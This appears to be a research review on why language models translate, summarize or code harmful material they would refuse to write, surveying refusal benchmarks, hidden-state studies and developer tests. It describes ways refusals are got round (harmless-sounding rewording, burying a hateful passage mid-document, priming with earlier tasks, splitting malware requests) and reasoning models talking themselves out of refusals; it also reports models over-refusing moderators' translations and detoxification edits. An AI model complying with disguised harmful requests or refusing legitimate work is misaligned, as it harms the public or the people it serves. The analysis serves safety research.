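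The researchers gave these documents to two sizes of Llama 2, with seven tasks and with no instruction. They counted a document as processed unless the answer contained a stock refusal phrase.

Both versions of Llama 2 complied most often with requests to summarize and least often with requests to translate. On the full set, the smaller version summarized about 26 percent of the documents and translated about 8 percent. The table gives the smaller version's results, in percent, on three subsets of 1,000 documents each.

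| Condition | Varied topics | Most toxic | Least toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 31.6 | 17.4 | 39.0 |
| Restoring capitals | 24.3 | 7.1 | 30.6 |
| Sentiment analysis | 19.2 | 10.5 | 31.4 |
| No instruction | 17.2 | 7.2 | 24.1 |
| Topic classification | 17.0 | 7.1 | 25.4 |
| Next sentence | 11.3 | 5.1 | 21.2 |
| Question answering | 10.2 | 9.4 | 23.6 |
| Translation | 10.1 | 2.3 | 19.0 |

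When Llama 2 received only the text of the varied documents, with no instruction, it engaged with 17.2 percent of them. It engaged with 31.6 percent when asked for a summary and 10.1 percent when asked for a translation. The documents were identical, so the difference must come from the instruction.

Llama 2 processed fewer of the most toxic documents in every condition, so its behavior depended on the documents' content as well as on the task. The toxicity scores come from a classifier of offensive language and are a poor measure of danger, since politely worded weapons instructions might score low.

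The researchers also gave 100 documents to Gemini Pro, an early predecessor of Gemini 3 Pro. It summarized 28 and translated 4. The sample is small, but the gap is large and in the same direction.

### Why the rankings differ

Both studies translated from English into Chinese, so the target language explains little of the difference between them. It could have slightly affected the newer study's results, because the classifier processed Chinese text for translation and English text for the other tasks.

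Studies differ more in how they measure success. According to *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, a study can count an attack as successful if the model didn't refuse, gave an answer that violated a policy, gave useful help towards a prohibited goal, or demonstrably completed the task. Fu and colleagues counted answers without a refusal, Chu and colleagues counted answers that a classifier labeled harmful, and neither group measured whether the answers gave useful help.

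A neutral summary of a hateful speech would count as processed in the older study and as harmless in the newer one, while a full translation of the same speech would count against the model in both. The newer measure therefore tends to produce lower rates for summarization than for translation. But counting non-refusals treats harmless answers as failures. *Cross-Task Defense* (2024), a study of how to train Llama models to refuse malicious documents, treated a lower processing rate as better on all five of its tasks, even sentiment analysis.

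But differences in how the studies labelled answers can't fully explain the gap. Gemini Pro translated only 4 of the 100 documents in the older test, and relabelling its answers could not raise that number to 50. The models in the newer study must have refused less often.

The two studies' results may differ partly because they used different documents. The older study used mostly answers to requests for help with wrongdoing, which the researchers obtained by bypassing the refusals of safety-trained models. The newer study used text containing hate, harassment, sexual content, violence and self-harm, much of which depicts or expresses something harmful without explaining how to do it. A model could reasonably translate a violent story but refuse to translate a guide to making a bomb.

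The choice of models also affects the ranking. Fu and colleagues left out Vicuna and two other models because they carried out tasks on almost every harmful document, so their ranking describes models that often refused. Chu and colleagues included Vicuna, along with Qwen3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which also complied often. When a model rarely refuses, its harmful response rate mostly reflects how much of the passage the answer reproduces, so translation ranks first. Llama 2 appears in both studies, but it gave so few harmful answers in Chu and colleagues' newer study that it barely affects the averages there.

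Both rankings may be correct. The older one shows which requests cautious models from 2023 refused, and the newer one shows which tasks produce the most flagged text across a mix of cautious and permissive models. To separate the effects, researchers would need to give the same documents to the same models and record both whether each model refused and whether its answer was harmful. Until then, it would be a mistake to call either translation or summarization the task on which language models are generally least safe.

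### Other tests of supplied text

*HarmBench* (2024), a widely used collection of 510 harmful requests, includes "contextual" requests that come with a piece of text for the model to use. Averaged over many attacks and open models, attacks succeeded considerably more often on contextual requests than on standard ones. These results are dated, and they concern a different situation, since the requests themselves were harmful and attackers were trying to make the model comply. Still, they suggest that supplied text can make refusal less likely even when the instruction is harmful.

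More recently, in *Translate, then Detect* (2025), researchers at Meta and two universities translated social media posts and comments from 17 languages into English so that an English classifier could check them for toxicity. Llama 3.1, a slightly newer relative of the Llama 3 model that scored best in the nine-task test, hindered this work by refusing to translate some of them. After extra training on translation examples, it refused less in every language. People checked a sample of the posts the original model had refused and found that the retrained model had translated all of them.

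Each real refusal leaves a moderator with an unchecked post. The original number of refusals is uncertain because the automatic detector made mistakes. Human checkers confirmed all the flagged refusals they examined in Thai and German, but only 40 percent of those in Levantine Arabic.

Models seem to refuse editing requests less often, at least when most of the text is ordinary. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to improve real Twitter posts about subjects such as abortion, atheism and Donald Trump. They were studying whether the edits shifted the opinions in the posts, but they also recorded refusals because some posts contained hate speech or other offensive language. GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model than GPT-5.2, refused 0.45 percent of the time. Seven others refused between 0.32 and 1.85 percent of the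 time, and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, refused 8.89 percent.

These percentages cover all the posts, not just the hateful ones, so the refusal rate for hateful posts must be higher, but we can't calculate it without knowing how many there were. Tsirtsis and colleagues also didn't record whether the edited posts were still hateful. Their results show that models rarely refuse to polish ordinary political posts, but not how they handle hateful ones.

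Models also refuse some edits that would make a text less harmful. In *LLM in the Loop* (2025), researchers asked GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, to remove the toxicity from sentences while keeping their meaning. They chose it over the larger GPT-4o, also from 2024, because it refused less in early trials, but it still refused some sentences. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examined the same kind of request in several languages. Models refused more often when the meaning of the text was more toxic, and when it attacked people for their nationality, religion or politics. Swear words made little difference.

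The models in that study responded to the text's meaning, which a simple filter for bad words could not do. But they sometimes refused even when the user wanted the hate removed. They recognised the harmful content but did not properly account for how the task would change it.

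## Why does a model process a document whose contents it would refuse to write?

Models can usually recognize harmful text when asked. The best-supported explanation for why they process it anyway is that this recognition often doesn't lead to a refusal when the task is routine. A plausible cause is safety training that covers some kinds of task more than others, though nobody has shown this directly. Some newer models may also process such text because their developers want them to, and existing studies can't distinguish that from an oversight.

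Much of the direct evidence comes from follow-up experiments by Chu and colleagues, who changed one condition at a time and had people label the answers. They used 94 hate passages and only the six older models from the main nine-task test (Gemma, Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo), so the results don't show how current models behave. Hate passages also produced the fewest harmful answers of any category in that test, and other kinds of content might give different results.

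### Safety training built on questions

Fu and colleagues suggested in 2023 that developers train models to be useful and to be safe on different kinds of requests. Instruction tuning includes many classic language tasks, such as summarization and translation, while safety training consists mainly of harmful questions. A model trained this way would learn to refuse a question about making a weapon but to summarize any document it receives.

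Chu and colleagues looked for this gap in hh-rlhf, a public dataset of human preferences from Anthropic. They read 500 entries and found none that resembled a translation task. This is weak evidence, because finding no such case in a sample of 500 is compatible with a true share of up to about 0.6 percent, or 600 entries in a dataset of 100,000. The dataset also dates from 2022, and none of the nine models in the main test came from Anthropic. The check can't show what is in the private data that OpenAI or Google uses.

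Fu and colleagues reasoned that if safety training uses mostly short questions, models should be less careful with long documents. They tested this indirectly by comparing long, short and randomly chosen harmful texts, and Llama 2 processed the long ones most often on most tasks.

Fu and colleagues' idea explains the differences between tasks less well. Translation is as much a classic language task as summarization, yet Llama 2 refused it most often. The researchers also think instruction tuning rarely includes restoring capital letters, which should make a model less likely to do it. But on documents about varied topics, Llama 2 restored capitals more often than it performed any other task except summarization.

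Training experiments give stronger support. *Cross-Task Defense* trained early Llama models on examples of refusing to summarize harmful documents, then tested them on four other tasks. Llama 2 processed 93.5 percent of the harmful documents in those tasks after training on 10 examples, and 38 percent after training on 500. Refusals learned on one document task therefore carry over to others, so a lack of such examples could explain why models comply. This may not be the reason commercial models comply, since their safety training is much more extensive.

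After similar training, with 500 refusal examples spread over five tasks, Llama 1 summarized only 29 percent of a set of harmless news articles, compared with 96 percent for Llama 2. Llama 1 seems to have learned to refuse the task itself rather than harmful content.

### What happens when a model has to check first

A model might process a harmful document because it never considers whether the document is harmful. Chu and colleagues tested this by telling six models to check each passage for safety before translating it. GPT-3.5 Turbo had translated every passage without the check, but its harmful response rate fell to 0.277 with it. The other five models' rates fell below 0.05. The models' actions matched their verdicts in more than 93.5 percent of cases, meaning they refused passages they had called harmful and translated those they had called harmless.

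Telling the models to skip the check made little difference to most of them, as we would expect if they weren't checking anyway. The exception was GPT-4 Turbo, whose rate rose by 0.234, so it had probably been doing some checking without being told to.

Chu and colleagues conclude that models can recognise harmful content but don't always use that ability. Their experiment supports the first claim better than the second. An instruction to check for safety also signals that the user cares about safety and would probably accept a refusal. The model may have recognised the hate all along and changed only its prediction of what the user wanted.

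### Harmfulness and refusal inside a model

To separate these possibilities, researchers have to look inside the model. As a model reads a prompt, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which it revises at every layer. Researchers can look for a concept in these numbers by averaging the hidden states for two kinds of prompt and subtracting one average from the other:

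*v* = mean *h* (harmful prompts) − mean *h* (harmless prompts)

The result is a direction, *v*. If adding *v* to the hidden states of a new prompt makes the model treat the prompt as harmful, *v* probably represents harmfulness.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, all released before 2025. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 would mean they were identical.

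They then asked the models whether harmless requests could cause harm. Pushing the hidden states along the harmfulness direction made the models answer that the requests could. Pushing along the refusal direction made models refuse ordinary requests, but they generally still answered "No" when asked about harm. The harmfulness direction therefore affects how the model judges a request, while the refusal direction mainly affects whether it declines.

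Whether a model refuses a request can differ from whether it internally represents the request as harmful. When the models accepted a harmful request, their hidden states often still resembled those for harmful requests that they refused, and when they refused a harmless request, they had often represented it as harmless. A model that refuses to translate an innocent text may therefore have correctly represented the text as harmless.

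Studies of newer models have found a similar separation. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a multilingual model that detected harm in its middle layers but produced refusals in its late layers. The model detected harm in much the same way for every language, but its refusals could still be uneven across languages.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studied when moral knowledge and refusal develop in OLMo 3, an open model with published training checkpoints. The representations the model uses to tell right from wrong formed during pretraining. The refusal direction had only a weak precursor at that stage (cosine similarity 0.155) and took shape in later training. In the finished model, refusal depended on a narrow signal of harm and made little use of the model's broader moral knowledge.

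This makes the training-data explanation more plausible. If a model learns to refuse almost entirely during later training, the examples in that training could determine which forms of request trigger a refusal. But the causal test covered only 42 pairs of requests on one model, and in a comparison with other models, Llama 3.1 seemed to draw on broader moral content when it refused.

### The same request in another form

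None of these studies of hidden states used a harmful document with a routine instruction. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest comparison. It tested eight open models on the same harmful requests in ordinary conversation and in a setting where the model could act by calling a software tool. In an intermediate condition, the model could see the tools but had to reply in words. The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused.

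| Model | Conversation | Tools visible | Told to use a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 82.6 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 97.1 | 74.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 96.8 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 94.5 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 94.1 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Gemma 4 (12B) | 93.5 | 85.0 | 78.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 89.2 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 72.5 | 53.5 | 45.4 |

Every model, including the two Llama 3.1 models from 2024, refused less when tools were visible, and even less when told to use one. The exact size of each drop is uncertain because the researchers used an automatic judge to detect compliance in conversation but looked for the relevant tool call in the other two conditions.

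The harmfulness of the requests was still easy to read from the models' hidden states in both settings. But at the same level of harmfulness in the hidden states, a model was much less likely to refuse in the tool setting. Rodríguez and colleagues describe this as a higher threshold for refusal.

A request to translate might raise the threshold for refusal in the same way. The model would detect that the weapons document is dangerous but would need a stronger signal to refuse than if the user had asked for the instructions directly. This is a guess by analogy, because the requests in the tool study were openly harmful and involved actions, not documents.

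According to *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a model that fails to represent harm needs more or better safety data, while one that represents harm but doesn't act on it needs a repair to the step that turns that representation into a refusal. Refusal rates can't show which problem a model has. The researchers tried to find out by measuring hidden states, but withdrew that analysis because the measurement was unreliable.

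### Reasoning models that notice and continue

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives more direct evidence of what they detected. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran several of these models on 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public safety test. They used other models to judge whether each answer was harmful and whether the reasoning had identified a risk.

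Most harmful answers came after the model had identified the risk (93.7 percent for DeepSeek-R1). In more than half of these cases, the model decided that a warning was enough and then answered. In most of the rest, it reinterpreted the user's purpose as innocent, for example educational.

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found the same pattern in open models after further training on mathematics or code. On 313 harmful requests, the original models gave harmful answers less than 5 percent of the time, while the retrained versions did so 60 to 95 percent of the time. When asked directly, the retrained models still classified 95 to 99 percent of the requests as unsafe. The extra training had made them more compliant without removing their ability to recognise harm.

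Yong and Bach attribute 20 to 60 percent of the harmful answers to models talking themselves out of a refusal, a much smaller share than Mao and colleagues report. The studies used different models and prompts, and counted these cases differently. Mao and colleagues include cases in which the model simply adds a warning and answers. Yong and Bach require at least one sentence of reasoning in which the model argues its way around its safety training.

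A model's reasoning seems to affect whether it refuses. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found that holding the written reasoning fixed made a model's final choice much more predictable. In one model that Yong and Bach examined, the internal signal for harmfulness weakened as the model generated innocent explanations, and strengthening the signal brought refusals back. A model's recognition of harm can therefore fade before it answers.

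These studies used direct requests, where the researchers could reasonably treat compliance as a failure. When the user supplies a document, a model's reasoning for complying may be sound. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a test for harmful steps in written reasoning, has separate labels for reading the user's intent charitably and for recasting the task as harmless. Thoughts such as "the user may be a moderator" or "this is only a translation" could receive either label. But Anthropic's exercise of imagining 1,000 senders calls for the first thought, and OpenAI's transformation exception comes close to the second.

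### Supplied text and remembered text

Models may also check text from the user less carefully than text they produce from memory. Chu and colleagues asked models to write posts about a fictional character, using either only a supplied passage or both the passage and their own knowledge. Restricting models to the passage raised the harmful response rate by 0.319 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.234 for Vicuna, 0.128 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.085 for Gemma. Llama 2 and Llama 3 gave no harmful answers in either condition.

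Chu and colleagues infer that remembered knowledge passes through a stricter filter. A simpler explanation is that the passages were hateful, so answers that stayed closer to them were more hateful. A model that could add its own material had more room to write something milder, even if it filtered neither source. The experiment doesn't separate refusals from softened answers, so it can't show which explanation is right.

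The harmful posts from Gemini 3 Pro in the main test are another reason for doubt. The model wrote them mostly from its own material, and a strict filter on remembered content should have stopped more of them.

There is some evidence that models use a distinct mechanism to produce harmful content. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that removing the parts of a model most involved in writing harmful answers greatly reduced its ability to produce them, but the model could still reason about harm. It would be useful to know whether a model altered in this way could still translate a harmful document. If it could, translation probably relies on a different mechanism from writing the same content unaided, and safety training aimed at one might miss the other.

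### Surrounding text and earlier requests

Some models are less likely to translate a document when more of it is harmful. Chu and colleagues varied the harmful share of a text of about 1,000 tokens from 10 to 100 percent and asked models to translate it. The harmful response rate was 0.489 lower at 100 percent than at 10 percent for Gemma, 0.344 lower for Llama 2, 0.322 lower for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.289 lower for Llama 3. GPT-3.5 Turbo translated nearly everything at any proportion.

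This fits the idea of a threshold, since more harmful text would give a stronger signal. Variety had a similar effect, with GPT-4 Turbo's rate 0.30 lower for five different hateful passages than for five copies of one. Repeating a passage to make the text longer had little effect on most models, although the rates for Llama 2 and Llama 3 rose as the text approached their context limits.

The position of the harmful passage also mattered. The four more cautious models gave harmful answers most often when it was in the middle of harmless text, and Llama 3's rate reached 0.800. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Vicuna gave fewer harmful answers in that case because they sometimes left the middle out of the translation.

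Translating a slightly harmful document is sometimes acceptable. For example, a model should usually translate the whole of a newspaper article that quotes one hateful paragraph. It is harder to defend letting the position of a harmful paragraph affect whether the model translates the document, because moving the paragraph doesn't make it more or less dangerous.

Earlier requests in a conversation also affect whether a model complies. In tests by Fu and colleagues, Llama 2 tended to keep complying or refusing as it had before. Asking for a summary first raised the share of varied harmful documents that it translated from 10.1 to 41.1 percent. Earlier translation requests, which it usually refused, lowered its compliance with most other tasks.

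After earlier tasks on an unrelated harmless document, Llama 2 translated 43.9 percent of the most toxic documents, up from 2.3 percent. The rate was slightly lower after the same tasks on a harmful document. The danger of the translated documents doesn't easily explain the increase, because it was the same in every condition. Fu and colleagues think that once the model has started being useful, it stops reassessing each new text.

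### How to tell a rule from an oversight

A model that translates a hateful passage may have identified it as hateful and correctly applied OpenAI's transformation exception, but that rule can't be the whole explanation. GPT-3.5 Turbo translated all 94 hate passages, although the tested version predates the exception, which was first published in May 2024. Qwen3, which comes from a different developer, translated nearly everything in the main test. OpenAI may have written down what its models already did.

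A good test would compare several requests about the same document. A model that follows the exception should refuse to write weapons instructions but translate a document that contains them. A model that judges only the task instruction would do the same, so these two requests wouldn't show which kind of model is being tested. Adding a stated plan to build the weapon wouldn't help much either, since the plan would be in the user's own words and both models could refuse because of it.

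The most informative test is to ask a model to translate the document and correct any mistakes, because only the content shows why the corrections would be dangerous. A model that follows OpenAI's rule should translate the text without fixing its technical errors, while one that hasn't taken the content into account would fix them. Researchers could also vary how much of the document is harmful. This should make little difference to a model that follows the rule, because the exception doesn't depend on the proportion.

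GPT-4 Turbo was sensitive to that proportion, but it too predates the published exception, and Chu and colleagues didn't include GPT-5.2 in the experiment. In the main test, GPT-5.2 added its own material to harmful passages, which suggests that at least part of its behavior wasn't intended.

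## Do models recognise malicious software when it is ordered as routine programming?

Models often fail to recognise malicious software when a request doesn't state the software's purpose. In *RMCBench*, Chen, Ning and colleagues (2024) tested eleven models that are now outdated. On average, the models refused 61 percent of requests that named a kind of malicious software or attack, but only 28 percent of requests that described what the program should do. They refused 7 percent of requests to translate malicious code into another programming language. Developers have since trained newer models to refuse more reliably, but their own tests in 2026 still show a tension between refusing attackers and helping defenders.

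Part of the difficulty lies in software itself, because a harmful program can do exactly what a useful one does.

### One specification, two programs

Suppose a user asks a model for a program that starts with the computer, finds documents changed since the day before, and copies them to a server every night. An administrator could use this program for backups, but an intruder who wanted to keep stealing a company's documents would need the same functions and could send the same specification word for word.

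The weapons document in the running example is about a weapon no matter who holds it. The copying program has no such fixed subject. Some details would help a model to guess what it is for:

| Detail | Suggests a backup | Suggests theft | Where a model could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | An icon and a log show that the program is running | Nothing shows that it is running | Specification or code |
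| Choice of files | Working documents | Saved passwords | Specification or code |
| Security software | The program works alongside it | The program is meant to go undetected | Specification or code |
| Server | The company owns it | A stranger owns it | Rarely anywhere, since an address doesn't show who owns it |
| Permission | The owner of the computers agreed | Nobody agreed | Outside the conversation |

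Secrecy is a useful sign that software is malicious, but some legitimate software also has to hide, such as a tool for recovering stolen laptops, which must go unnoticed by whoever is using the laptop. Knowing that the computer's owner had given permission would settle the matter, but a model usually has only the user's word for this. Most users don't mention permission, just as people who ask for a backup tool rarely think to add that the computers are theirs.

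A coding agent, a model that can read and edit a project's files and run programs, may have access to more than the specification. The project's documentation or function names can reveal what the software is for. But an attacker can withhold that context by requesting the parts separately, as attackers did in a 2025 espionage campaign.

Even a model that understood code perfectly would therefore make mistakes. Researchers testing whether models recognise malicious software have to include some sign of its purpose, and their results depend heavily on which sign they choose.

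### Naming the purpose or only the function

Chen and colleagues collected 392 repositories of real malicious software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise what the programs did. After checking and editing the summaries, they turned 182 of them into requests for new code. Eighty of these requests contained a giveaway word such as "virus" or "attack", and the other 102 described only what the program should do. They also gave the models existing malicious code, with 100 requests to complete it and 91 to translate it.

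The table shows the percentage of requests that eight of the models refused. The other three refused less than a quarter of the requests in every condition, which lowers the averages.

| Model | New code, purpose named | New code, function only | Completion | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (13B) | 88.8 | 69.6 | 28.0 | 9.9 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 82.5 | 43.1 | 23.0 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder (7B) | 81.3 | 44.1 | 14.0 | 9.9 |
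| Code Llama (13B) | 78.8 | 18.6 | 7.0 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 76.3 | 28.4 | 35.0 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4 | 75.0 | 35.3 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| MPT (7B) | 75.0 | 36.3 | 38.0 | 28.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70.0 | 22.6 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of all eleven | 60.8 | 28.4 | 15.4 | 7.3 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that models are less likely to refuse a request for malicious code when a description of the code's function replaces the keyword. Their comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the 102 requests are not rewordings of the other 80. The researchers sorted the descriptions by whether they contained a keyword, and programs that people can describe without one may be more ambiguous on average. If some of these requests resembled the nightly backup, a model was right to accept them.

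A later benchmark, MalwareBench, compares different wordings of the same requests. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire*, had experts write 320 requests for malicious programs, then gave them to 29 models both directly and in versions produced by 11 known attack methods. The models refused about 61 percent of the direct requests, but only about 32 percent when the most effective method restated them in harmless-sounding language.

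Rewording can also change a request's meaning, in which case accepting it might be harmless. Li and colleagues scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 4 for complete, working malicious code, with 1 for an irrelevant answer. The harmless-sounding versions averaged 2.25, the highest score of any method. This suggests many of the answers still served the original purpose, and the models relied heavily on how the request sounded.

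An obvious attempt to manipulate a model can make it more likely to refuse. Chen and colleagues combined 100 of their function-only requests with well-known jailbreaks, texts meant to make a model ignore its rules. GPT-4 refused 56 percent of these, compared with 35 percent of the function-only requests without a jailbreak. The jailbreak seems to have been a clearer sign of bad intent than the software. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate fell from 23 to 4 percent, probably because people had designed most of the jailbreaks for that model.

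In MalwareBench, the harmfulness of answers also varied with the type of program requested. Requests for programs that steal information drew the most harmful answers, with an average score of 1.82, while those for downloading and spreading malicious software averaged 0.79. Li and colleagues suggest that training data may cover some kinds of malicious software better than others, or that some developers apply stricter rules to certain kinds. The difference could also reflect the dual-use problem, since many legitimate programs, including backup and monitoring tools, collect and send information, but few spread themselves from one computer to another.

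More detail in a request should make its purpose easier to judge, and Li and colleagues report that models refused detailed requests more often than vague ones (66.7 versus 47.5 percent). However, they print the two figures in an order that implies the reverse, so this result needs confirmation.

### Working on code the user already has

For the code completion task, Chen and colleagues removed an average of 3.8 lines from each program and made sure that the remaining code still showed that it was malicious. Models therefore had more evidence of the program's purpose than a short description could give, but they refused much less often than when asked to write new code.

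The models may have had trouble understanding the code, but GPT-3.5 could evidently describe what much of it did. It had written the summaries on which the researchers based their requests for new code, although people corrected them. Yet it translated every program it received, which fits the earlier finding that a model can recognise harmful content and still process it when the task instruction sounds routine.

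These refusal rates measure whether models complied, not whether their answers added harm. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the answers and told it to assume that all supplied code was malicious. Any working translation counted as harmful, and so did any completion, even if the added lines were harmless on their own. The programs came from public GitHub repositories with at least 200 stars, so anyone could already download the originals. A translation could still help an attacker if it ran on computers where the original didn't, but the labels don't identify such cases.

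Completing a program is closer to filling the gaps in the weapons document than to translating it. Under OpenAI's transformation exception, a model may translate harmful instructions but may not work out their missing parts, although it is unclear how far the exception applies to code. Nine of the eleven models refused completion more often than translation, but they can't have been following the exception, because they predate its publication or come from other developers. Most of the nine also completed far more programs than they refused.

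RMCBench has no repair task, which is an important omission because repair may be where a model helps an attacker most. Malicious software that crashes is useless to an attacker, and a one-line correction can make it work. The user may also show the model only the few lines that fail, perhaps with an error message about a lost connection, which would give it even less evidence of the program's purpose than the completion task does.

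### Does the programming format itself reduce refusals?

Coding models seem to refuse harmful requests for information more readily than harmful requests for code. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, describe an unpublished study in which they compared the two kinds of request on thirteen coding models. For example, a user might ask how a keylogger (a program that records what someone types) works, or ask the model to write one. The models refused nearly all the requests for information, but their refusal rates for code were between 4.5 and 71.8 percentage points lower.

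This is the wrong way round for preventing harm, since a person can run a finished program but still has to apply an explanation. The reason may be that safety training consists mainly of questions in ordinary language, as Fu and colleagues suggested for document tasks. Models may also be stricter about some of the subjects in the requests for information, which came from AdvBench, a general collection of harmful requests that includes threatening emails, while most of the requests for code came from collections about malicious software.

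Placing a request inside a programming task could also affect whether a model gives other kinds of forbidden answers. MalwareBench offers limited evidence on this. One of its 11 attack methods uses the structure of a program to carry the request, but the requests were for malicious software. The method was a serious weakness for some models but not all. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, resisted it less well than any of the other methods. Qwen-Coder-Turbo, a programming model from the same year, resisted it well but was weaker against a method that substitutes words.

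Newer models are probably harder to mislead in this way. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in long tasks. It bases this on its own tests and on jailbreak attempts by people inside and outside the company. But the claim covers jailbreaks in general, and a model can improve greatly on average and still refuse less often when a request looks like code. The improvement therefore doesn't show that this gap has closed.

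### Why the benchmark scores don't line up

Models refused 28.7 percent of RMCBench's requests overall, but this figure depends on the mix of requests. About 60 percent of them are for new code. The same models would have refused 7 percent if every request had asked for translation, and 61 percent if every request had named a malicious purpose.

Young and Moody found similar problems across thirteen collections of malicious programming requests published since 2023. The collections range from 100 to 12,662 requests, and their designs differ so much that refusal rates from two of them may not measure the same thing:

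- CyberSecEval, a series of tests that began in 2023, combines requests for code with requests for security knowledge, so an overall refusal rate would mix the two.
- RedCode (2024) gives coding agents risky tasks in a sandbox, an isolated environment where their actions can do no damage. It tests what an agent does as well as what it writes.
- CySecBench, the largest collection, covers ten kinds of cyberattack. Its creators reported that attempts to get around refusals succeeded 17.4 percent of the time with Claude and 88.4 percent with Gemini.

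CyberSecEval's early versions and RedCode are history as tests of current models, but their designs still matter because researchers reuse old collections.

In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), Young and Moody tried to build a more consistent collection from 3,133 requests in four earlier ones, including RMCBench and MalwareBench. Five language models, each from a different company, judged whether each request was for executable code or for knowledge, and the majority decided the label. The models agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.876, where 1 is perfect agreement. The final collection has 1,554 requests for code and 388 for knowledge.

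This makes it possible to report separate refusal rates for code and knowledge, but it doesn't address the dual-use problem, because the five models judged only what form the answer should take. Judging whether the program would be malicious is much harder and would probably produce less agreement. The paper also reports no refusal rates, so it gives researchers a better starting point but no new evidence about how models behave.

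The measured refusal rate can depend as much on the judge as on the requests. Li and colleagues had three language models label the same answers to their disguised requests. GPT-4o labelled 45 percent of the answers as refusals, GPT-4o mini 63 percent, and Llama 3.3 41 percent. For answers from one programming model, WizardCoder V1.1, the figures were 50, 53 and 14 percent respectively. When the researchers compared the judges with experts on 300 answers, GPT-4o's refusal labels matched the experts' about 90 percent of the time, and GPT-4o mini's matched 74 percent of the time.

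The published averages for MalwareBench are also inconsistent. Li and colleagues say that the attack methods reduced the refusal rate to 39.92 percent. They also give rates of 51.50 percent for programming models and 41.47 percent for general models, and an average over both groups can't be lower than either. Averaging their full results over the three judges gives 49.65 percent. The attacks clearly made models refuse less, but the drop was perhaps ten points smaller than a fall to 39.92 percent.

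Young and Moody report that none of the thirteen collections included a standard measure of agreement between judges on the refusal labels. Chen and colleagues did check a sample of their labels by hand, and they agreed with GPT-4 on 237 of 269 answers. Most of the disagreements were over meaningless or incomplete answers that GPT-4 had labelled harmful.

A low refusal rate can also make a weak model look more dangerous than it is. Some small models in MalwareBench accepted requests but produced irrelevant code. DeepSeek-R1, a much more capable reasoning model, refused about a third of the disguised requests and had the highest average harm score of the 29 models, at 2.45. OpenAI's o1-preview, another reasoning model, refused about 77 percent and scored 0.82. A more capable model gives more harmful answers when it complies, so it needs a higher refusal rate to be equally safe.

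RMCBench and MalwareBench contain only malicious requests. A model that refused to write any code would get a perfect score on both, so their results can't show whether a model with a high refusal rate recognises malicious requests or just refuses anything related to security.

### What developers find when they test coding agents

Developers' own tests are more recent and sometimes include legitimate security work. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 refused all 150 malicious requests in one test of agentic programming, according to the press report *Anthropic’s new model is its latest frontier in the AI agent battle*. The model did worse in a test with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the requests included creating malicious software and writing code for attacks that flood a service with traffic.

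Later Claude models differ in which error they make more often. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with harmless and dual-use security tasks but refused malicious requests least often.

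A refusal threshold like the one Rodríguez and colleagues described would explain why these results tend to go together. Training that lowers the threshold will make the model refuse more attackers and more defenders, and training that raises it will do the opposite. The model can help defenders more often without helping attackers more often only if it gets better at telling them apart.

Sonnet 5's results look like a lower threshold for refusing, and Opus 5.5's look like a higher one. If Opus 5.5 helps many more defenders and only a few more attackers, it may also have become better at telling them apart. Anthropic's summary of the tests ranks the models but doesn't give the rates, so we can't tell whether this happened.

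Anthropic ran the Opus 5.5 tests without the extra safeguards it applies in its products, including guard models that block some legitimate work as well as malicious requests. Anthropic says it has temporarily set a wider safety margin for Opus 5.5 while it tries to reduce false alarms. Attackers and some defenders should therefore get less help from the product than the tests suggest.

Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 5 treat one dual-use task, searching for software vulnerabilities, differently depending on the form of the code. Users at every access level can search source code, which people write and read. The safeguards block the same search in compiled binaries, which computers run, because attackers more commonly need that kind of help. A company usually has the source code of its own software, while an outsider often has only the binary, so the form of the code is a rough substitute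 for knowing who is asking.

The rule seems to reduce false alarms. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi says that model's classifiers intervene 85 percent less often than those of Claude Fable, a more capable Anthropic model, and attributes part of the difference to the rule on source code. But the rule only roughly separates defenders from attackers. A hospital checking a program it bought may have no access to the source code, and an attacker can download the source code of any open-source project.

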